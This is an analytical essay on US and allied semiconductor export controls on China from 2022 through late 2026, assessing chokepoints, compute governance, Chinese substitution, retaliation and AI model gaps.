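Estevez called the American controls a "down payment" to show the allies that the United States was willing to bear costs itself. Talks sped up afterwards. In January 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow with controls of their own.

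Japan and the Netherlands imposed their controls through their own laws. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. The Dutch rules took effect that September and covered ASML's newer ArF immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. Neither government named China in its rules. The three countries still disagreed about which companies and tools to restrict, and about whether their citizens could service machines already in China, with the United States taking the stricter position on each point.

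Khan had hoped to win allies over with research money and new markets for their equipment, but pressure seems to have mattered more. One person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was ready to threaten the allies. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said Japan had wanted to keep AI out of China's military, but also that its government could accept the lost sales more easily than a conflict with Washington. The agreement shows that Khan was right to think the three countries could act together. It also gives some support to Bown's doubts about how long allies would put up with such arrangements.

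In October 2023 the Commerce Department revised its rules, mainly because companies had found ways round them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips to create versions for China, the A800 and H800, that could still do almost as much calculation. The department dropped the test for connection speed. The rules now covered any data-centre chip with a computing-power score of at least 4,800, and chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they packed enough computing power into a small area. The department added this second test because buyers might combine many smaller chips. It had proposed letting Nvidia sell something close to the A800, but the White House and other agencies overruled it.

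Because Chinese firms could also buy through foreign subsidiaries, the revised rules applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated and added licence requirements for more than 40 other countries. For some lithography machines, the department reduced the minimum share of American content that triggers US jurisdiction to zero. This extended US controls to older ASML machines that the Dutch rules had left out, which can still make advanced chips by printing one pattern in several passes. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024.

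In December 2024, the United States revised the controls again, banning sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. HBM consists of memory chips stacked close to the processor. The best AI chips use it because they waste much of their computing power if data reaches them too slowly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made nearly all HBM, and Chinese firms had not yet mastered even the older types. HBM fits CSET's definition of a chokepoint well, but the 2021 brief had focused on logic chips.

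Other parts of the December package closed gaps in the equipment rules. Toolmakers had been able to supply restricted Chinese fabs from factories outside the United States as long as no Americans took part. A new foreign direct product rule covered those sales, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. The department also added 140 companies to the Entity List, including several suspected of working for Huawei. CSIS uses SMIC as an example of why end-use controls were hard to enforce. The company had connected an advanced fab to an older one with an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so tools licensed for the older fab could help make advanced chips. In the new rules, the department told exporters to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

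### Compute governance

By 2024 some researchers were using the same facts about the supply chain to support a broader project. Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, for four reasons:

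- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is highly concentrated, so a regulator has only a few firms to deal with.

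Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, to direct computing power towards beneficial projects, or to enforce rules, such as limits on the size of training runs. Sastry and colleagues warn that such powers could invade privacy and concentrate control over AI, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They expect the approach to become less effective over time as more efficient algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

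CSET's argument and compute governance both depend on a concentrated supply chain. CSET's argument also needs the few producers to be American or allied, because its aim is to limit what China can do. A regulator who wants to oversee every developer, including American ones, mainly needs the producers to be few and willing to cooperate. The two aims can conflict. A government that wants to see what Chinese developers are doing has reason to keep them buying chips from known suppliers or renting them from foreign cloud companies. Cutting them off gives them a reason to build a separate supply chain that no outside regulator can inspect. Khan's 2021 proposal to keep selling AI chips to China while recording the buyers was an early attempt to serve both aims. The 2022 rules largely replaced the recording of buyers with restrictions on sales.

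In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied some of the tools of compute governance to nearly the whole world. Officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost every country. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, China and other states under US arms embargoes remained cut off, and most other countries received quotas. Data-centre operators could qualify for more chips by meeting security and reporting conditions. Washington would have learned a great deal about where the world's AI chips were, but the rule's purpose was still to contain China and keep the largest data centres in friendly countries, not to supervise American developers.

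The rule also put friendly states such as Poland, Switzerland and India under quotas. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that selling more chips abroad means more will probably reach China, but restricting sales leaves more room for Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration gave more weight to the danger of helping Chinese suppliers. David Sacks, its senior adviser on AI, said in May 2025 that the rule had to go, and the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal five days later, before companies had to comply with most of it.

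The administration still wanted to stop smuggling, so the narrower idea of checking where chips are after a sale has persisted. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 1,000 km away. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing, but not whether a Chinese company is renting it over the internet. The method would also fail if someone extracted the key.

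The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such features. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. According to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the bill was still pending in Congress at the end of April 2026.

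## How the argument has fared against events, 2023 to December 2026

### Whether the chokepoints held

At the end of 2026, China still had no EUV machine that could make chips, but it had started to build its own ArF immersion machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the planned output at five a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

| Item | CSET's finding, January 2021 | China's latest known position |
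|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Chokepoint: only ASML made the machines | A prototype that had made no chips by August 2026 |
| ArF immersion lithography | Chokepoint: the best Chinese machine was for 90 nm | Production began in 2026, on a very small scale |
| Other equipment | Mostly chokepoints, except most etching machines | Fast growth in etching and deposition |
| EDA software | Chokepoint: American firms held 96 percent of the world market | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens still held over 70 percent of the Chinese market in 2025 |
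| Photoresists | Chokepoint for the most advanced kinds | Chinese firms still sold mainly older kinds in 2025 |

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a state-backed team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that generates extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Chinese announcements of further progress followed in October 2026, though Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was not persuaded that ASML had a rival yet. CSET's forecast that China would need at least a decade from 2021 to produce commercial machines could still prove right.

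The 2021 assessment of ArF immersion has become dated faster. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese production moved from prototypes towards limited commercial use in July 2026. The first machines were due that year at SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which relays a report based on two unnamed sources. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. An output of five machines a year does not refute that forecast, since a single large fab needs dozens, but ASML's shares still fell more than 7 percent in a day.

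In September 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone and found a 7 nm processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made without EUV. SMIC used imported ArF immersion machines and multipatterning. One exposure on such a machine can print lines about 40 nm wide at best. For finer patterns, engineers split the design into several sparser ones and print them in turn, or use the edges of each printed line as a template for two thinner lines. Each extra round takes machine time and adds chances for error. If each added step spoiled 2 percent of the chips, 30 steps would spoil about 45 percent.

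TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips with such machines too, but SMIC's cost more to make. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for its most advanced chips and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield on Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent.

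Chinese output of AI chips remained low. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei also had a stock of chips made by TSMC rather than SMIC. Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had produced more than two million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip) for intermediaries that concealed Huawei's role. That would be enough for a million Ascend 910C processors, which use two dies each. Huawei's sales are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese fabs can produce.

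The delay in controlling ArF immersion machines also helped SMIC. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 15 percent in Khan's brief to 36 percent in 2024, partly because Chinese fabs bought ahead of expected restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML expected the share to be about 20 percent in 2026.

High-bandwidth memory, which the 2021 list did not single out, became one of the tightest limits on Chinese AI chips. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. SK Hynix started volume production of HBM3E in March 2024. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts CXMT's yield, the share of its output that is usable, at 20 to 30 percent. SK Hynix's yield is roughly 70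 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*. CXMT went ahead despite its low yield because memory was scarce in China and foreign suppliers could not legally make up the shortage.

### Whether denial sped up substitution

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS argued that the controls push Chinese buyers to "design out" American suppliers. A Chinese fab may be allowed to buy an American machine today, but it cannot know whether it will get spare parts next year. It therefore has reason to choose a Chinese or Japanese machine even if the American one is better, and even for old nodes that no rule covers. A Chinese toolmaker that wins the sale gains revenue and, just as usefully, fault reports from engineers on a working production line. The American firm loses income that would have paid for research.

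Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was already trying to replace foreign suppliers. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and issued its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. The accounts of Naura, China's largest equipment maker, give this reply some support. Naura's revenue roughly tripled from 3.3 billion yuan in 2018 to 9.7 billion in 2021, before the controls of October 2022, and tripled again to 29.8 billion in 2024. The earlier growth cannot be a response to the 2022 rules, though some of it may be a response to American action against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC. Tripling sales from a larger base is also harder, so the controls may still have contributed to the later growth.

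Chinese state policy and American export controls both pushed Chinese chipmakers toward domestic equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment in new capacity. Beijing had long wanted fabs to buy Chinese equipment, but the fabs preferred better foreign machines. The American controls gave them a commercial reason to buy Chinese ones.

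Chinese firms have progressed fastest in etching, where AMEC was already supplying TSMC before 2021, and slowest in EUV, which China has never been able to buy. If denial were the main cause of substitution, they should have advanced most where denial was strictest, so technical difficulty seems to matter more than motive. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, but this is a weak comparison because KLA mainly makes inspection machines.

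The best evidence on costs to American companies comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues used supply-chain data to compare American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls with similar suppliers whose customers had not. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers not under controls. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent after adjusting for market movements, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

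Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that these suppliers replaced the lost business with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. This is weak evidence against Khan's expectation that demand would move to fabs in democracies, because the study covers many industries and mostly concerns bans on named companies, whereas Khan was writing about long-term sales of fab equipment. A fall in share prices also reflects what investors feared, and the boom in AI chips has since brought many semiconductor companies far more revenue than they lost in China.

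### Whether the coalition held

China also used chokepoints of its own. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it added licence requirements for seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped a Chicago plant for a week.

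Washington answered in May 2025 by restricting sales to China of EDA software, one of the few chokepoints Khan thought the United States could control alone. It lifted the restriction in early July, after Beijing agreed to release rare earths. In October, China announced a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. It would have required Chinese permission to trade some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the value. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping that month, China suspended the rule for a year. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed firms.

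Khan's 2021 forecast looks right about gallium and wrong about how severely China would retaliate. As he and his colleagues had expected, the gallium controls raised prices but did not stop chip production. He had thought drastic retaliation was unlikely, but the magnet controls were drastic enough to win concessions. China could respond to pressure on one industry by putting pressure on another. A survey of the semiconductor supply chain was unlikely to reveal how much harm the loss of these magnets could do, because most of them go into motors in cars and other machines.

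AI chips became part of the same bargaining. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 export limits, but the Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025. The administration reversed that decision in July, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to the talks on magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Later that year Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing power.

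Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China one by one, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan to China so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The department approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

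Few chips arrived at first, because Beijing restricted imports to protect its own suppliers. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences followed in August. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 16 November Washington said that it would tighten its controls again, and the next day Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these products to China.

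These reversals weakened the American case to the allies. The Netherlands and Japan had given up equipment sales partly to keep China from making advanced AI chips, and the United States was now selling China better chips than Chinese fabs could produce. Neither ally dropped its 2023 controls in response, but both faced a new demand from Congress.

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. In July congressional leaders moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and a bill on AI chip sales. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026). Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December.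 By then negotiators had softened the ban on servicing to let ASML maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. As of 4 December Congress had neither published nor passed the combined defence bill.

The Dutch government objected repeatedly to the MATCH Act. In mid-November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" while standing beside the French president in Paris (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026).

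Supporters of the bill can point out that the Dutch government let the EUV licence lapse in 2019 and adopted controls in 2023 only after American pressure, so a deadline may work again. But every such episode gives allies more reason to reduce their exposure to American rules, as Bown, and Farrell and Newman, warned. The Dutch complaint is largely about who decides, and the Dutch government still restricts ASML's most advanced machines itself. The coalition that Khan proposed exists, but the United States has often treated its partners as suppliers it can direct, which he advised against.

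### Whether control of chips gave leverage over AI

Estimates of China's AI chip output vary, but all are far below Nvidia's. Chris McGuire, who helped write the controls in the Biden administration, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei's production that year equalled about 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power. He expected that share to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire has an interest in defending the controls, and others give higher estimates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected Huawei to ship about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times Kessler's figure, partly because it included the dies from TSMC. Nvidia sold millions of chips that year, and they were more powerful than Huawei's.

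The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. They were still some months behind at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a twentieth of its rival's computing power would be about two years behind if nothing else differed.

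One reason is that Chinese developers also use foreign chips. DeepSeek trained the V3 model that made it famous on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its engineers also found ways to get more out of each chip. Other companies rent chips in foreign data centres, a practice that the bill on AI chip sales would restrict. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Comparisons of released models may also understate the American lead, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

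Distillation is another explanation. A developer asks a strong model questions, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model on them, so one expensive answer can be used many times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples and used these to train an Alibaba model.

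An American official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much it contributes. The projects that Reuters describes are small, and one from February 2026 still used GPT-4o, by then an old model. Distillation would help explain why Chinese models trail American ones by some months, since nobody can copy a model before gaining access to it, but learning from published research would produce the same delay. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao 2026) reports that American developers also now build products on openly released Chinese models.

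Developers who use distillation still need chips to train the new model and serve its users, and distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. A shortage of chips may therefore limit how many people and companies can use Chinese AI more than it limits the quality of the best Chinese model. The evidence fits Khan and Flynn's prediction of higher costs and delay better than it fits any hope of keeping China years behind.

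Khan had also hoped that exporters could decide who in China got advanced chips and for what purpose. That works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them. In November 2026 Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Their rated computing power is about equal to that of 760,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, close to a year of Huawei's shipments by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Chinese internet companies wanted the chips, but their government preferred to make them buy from domestic suppliers.
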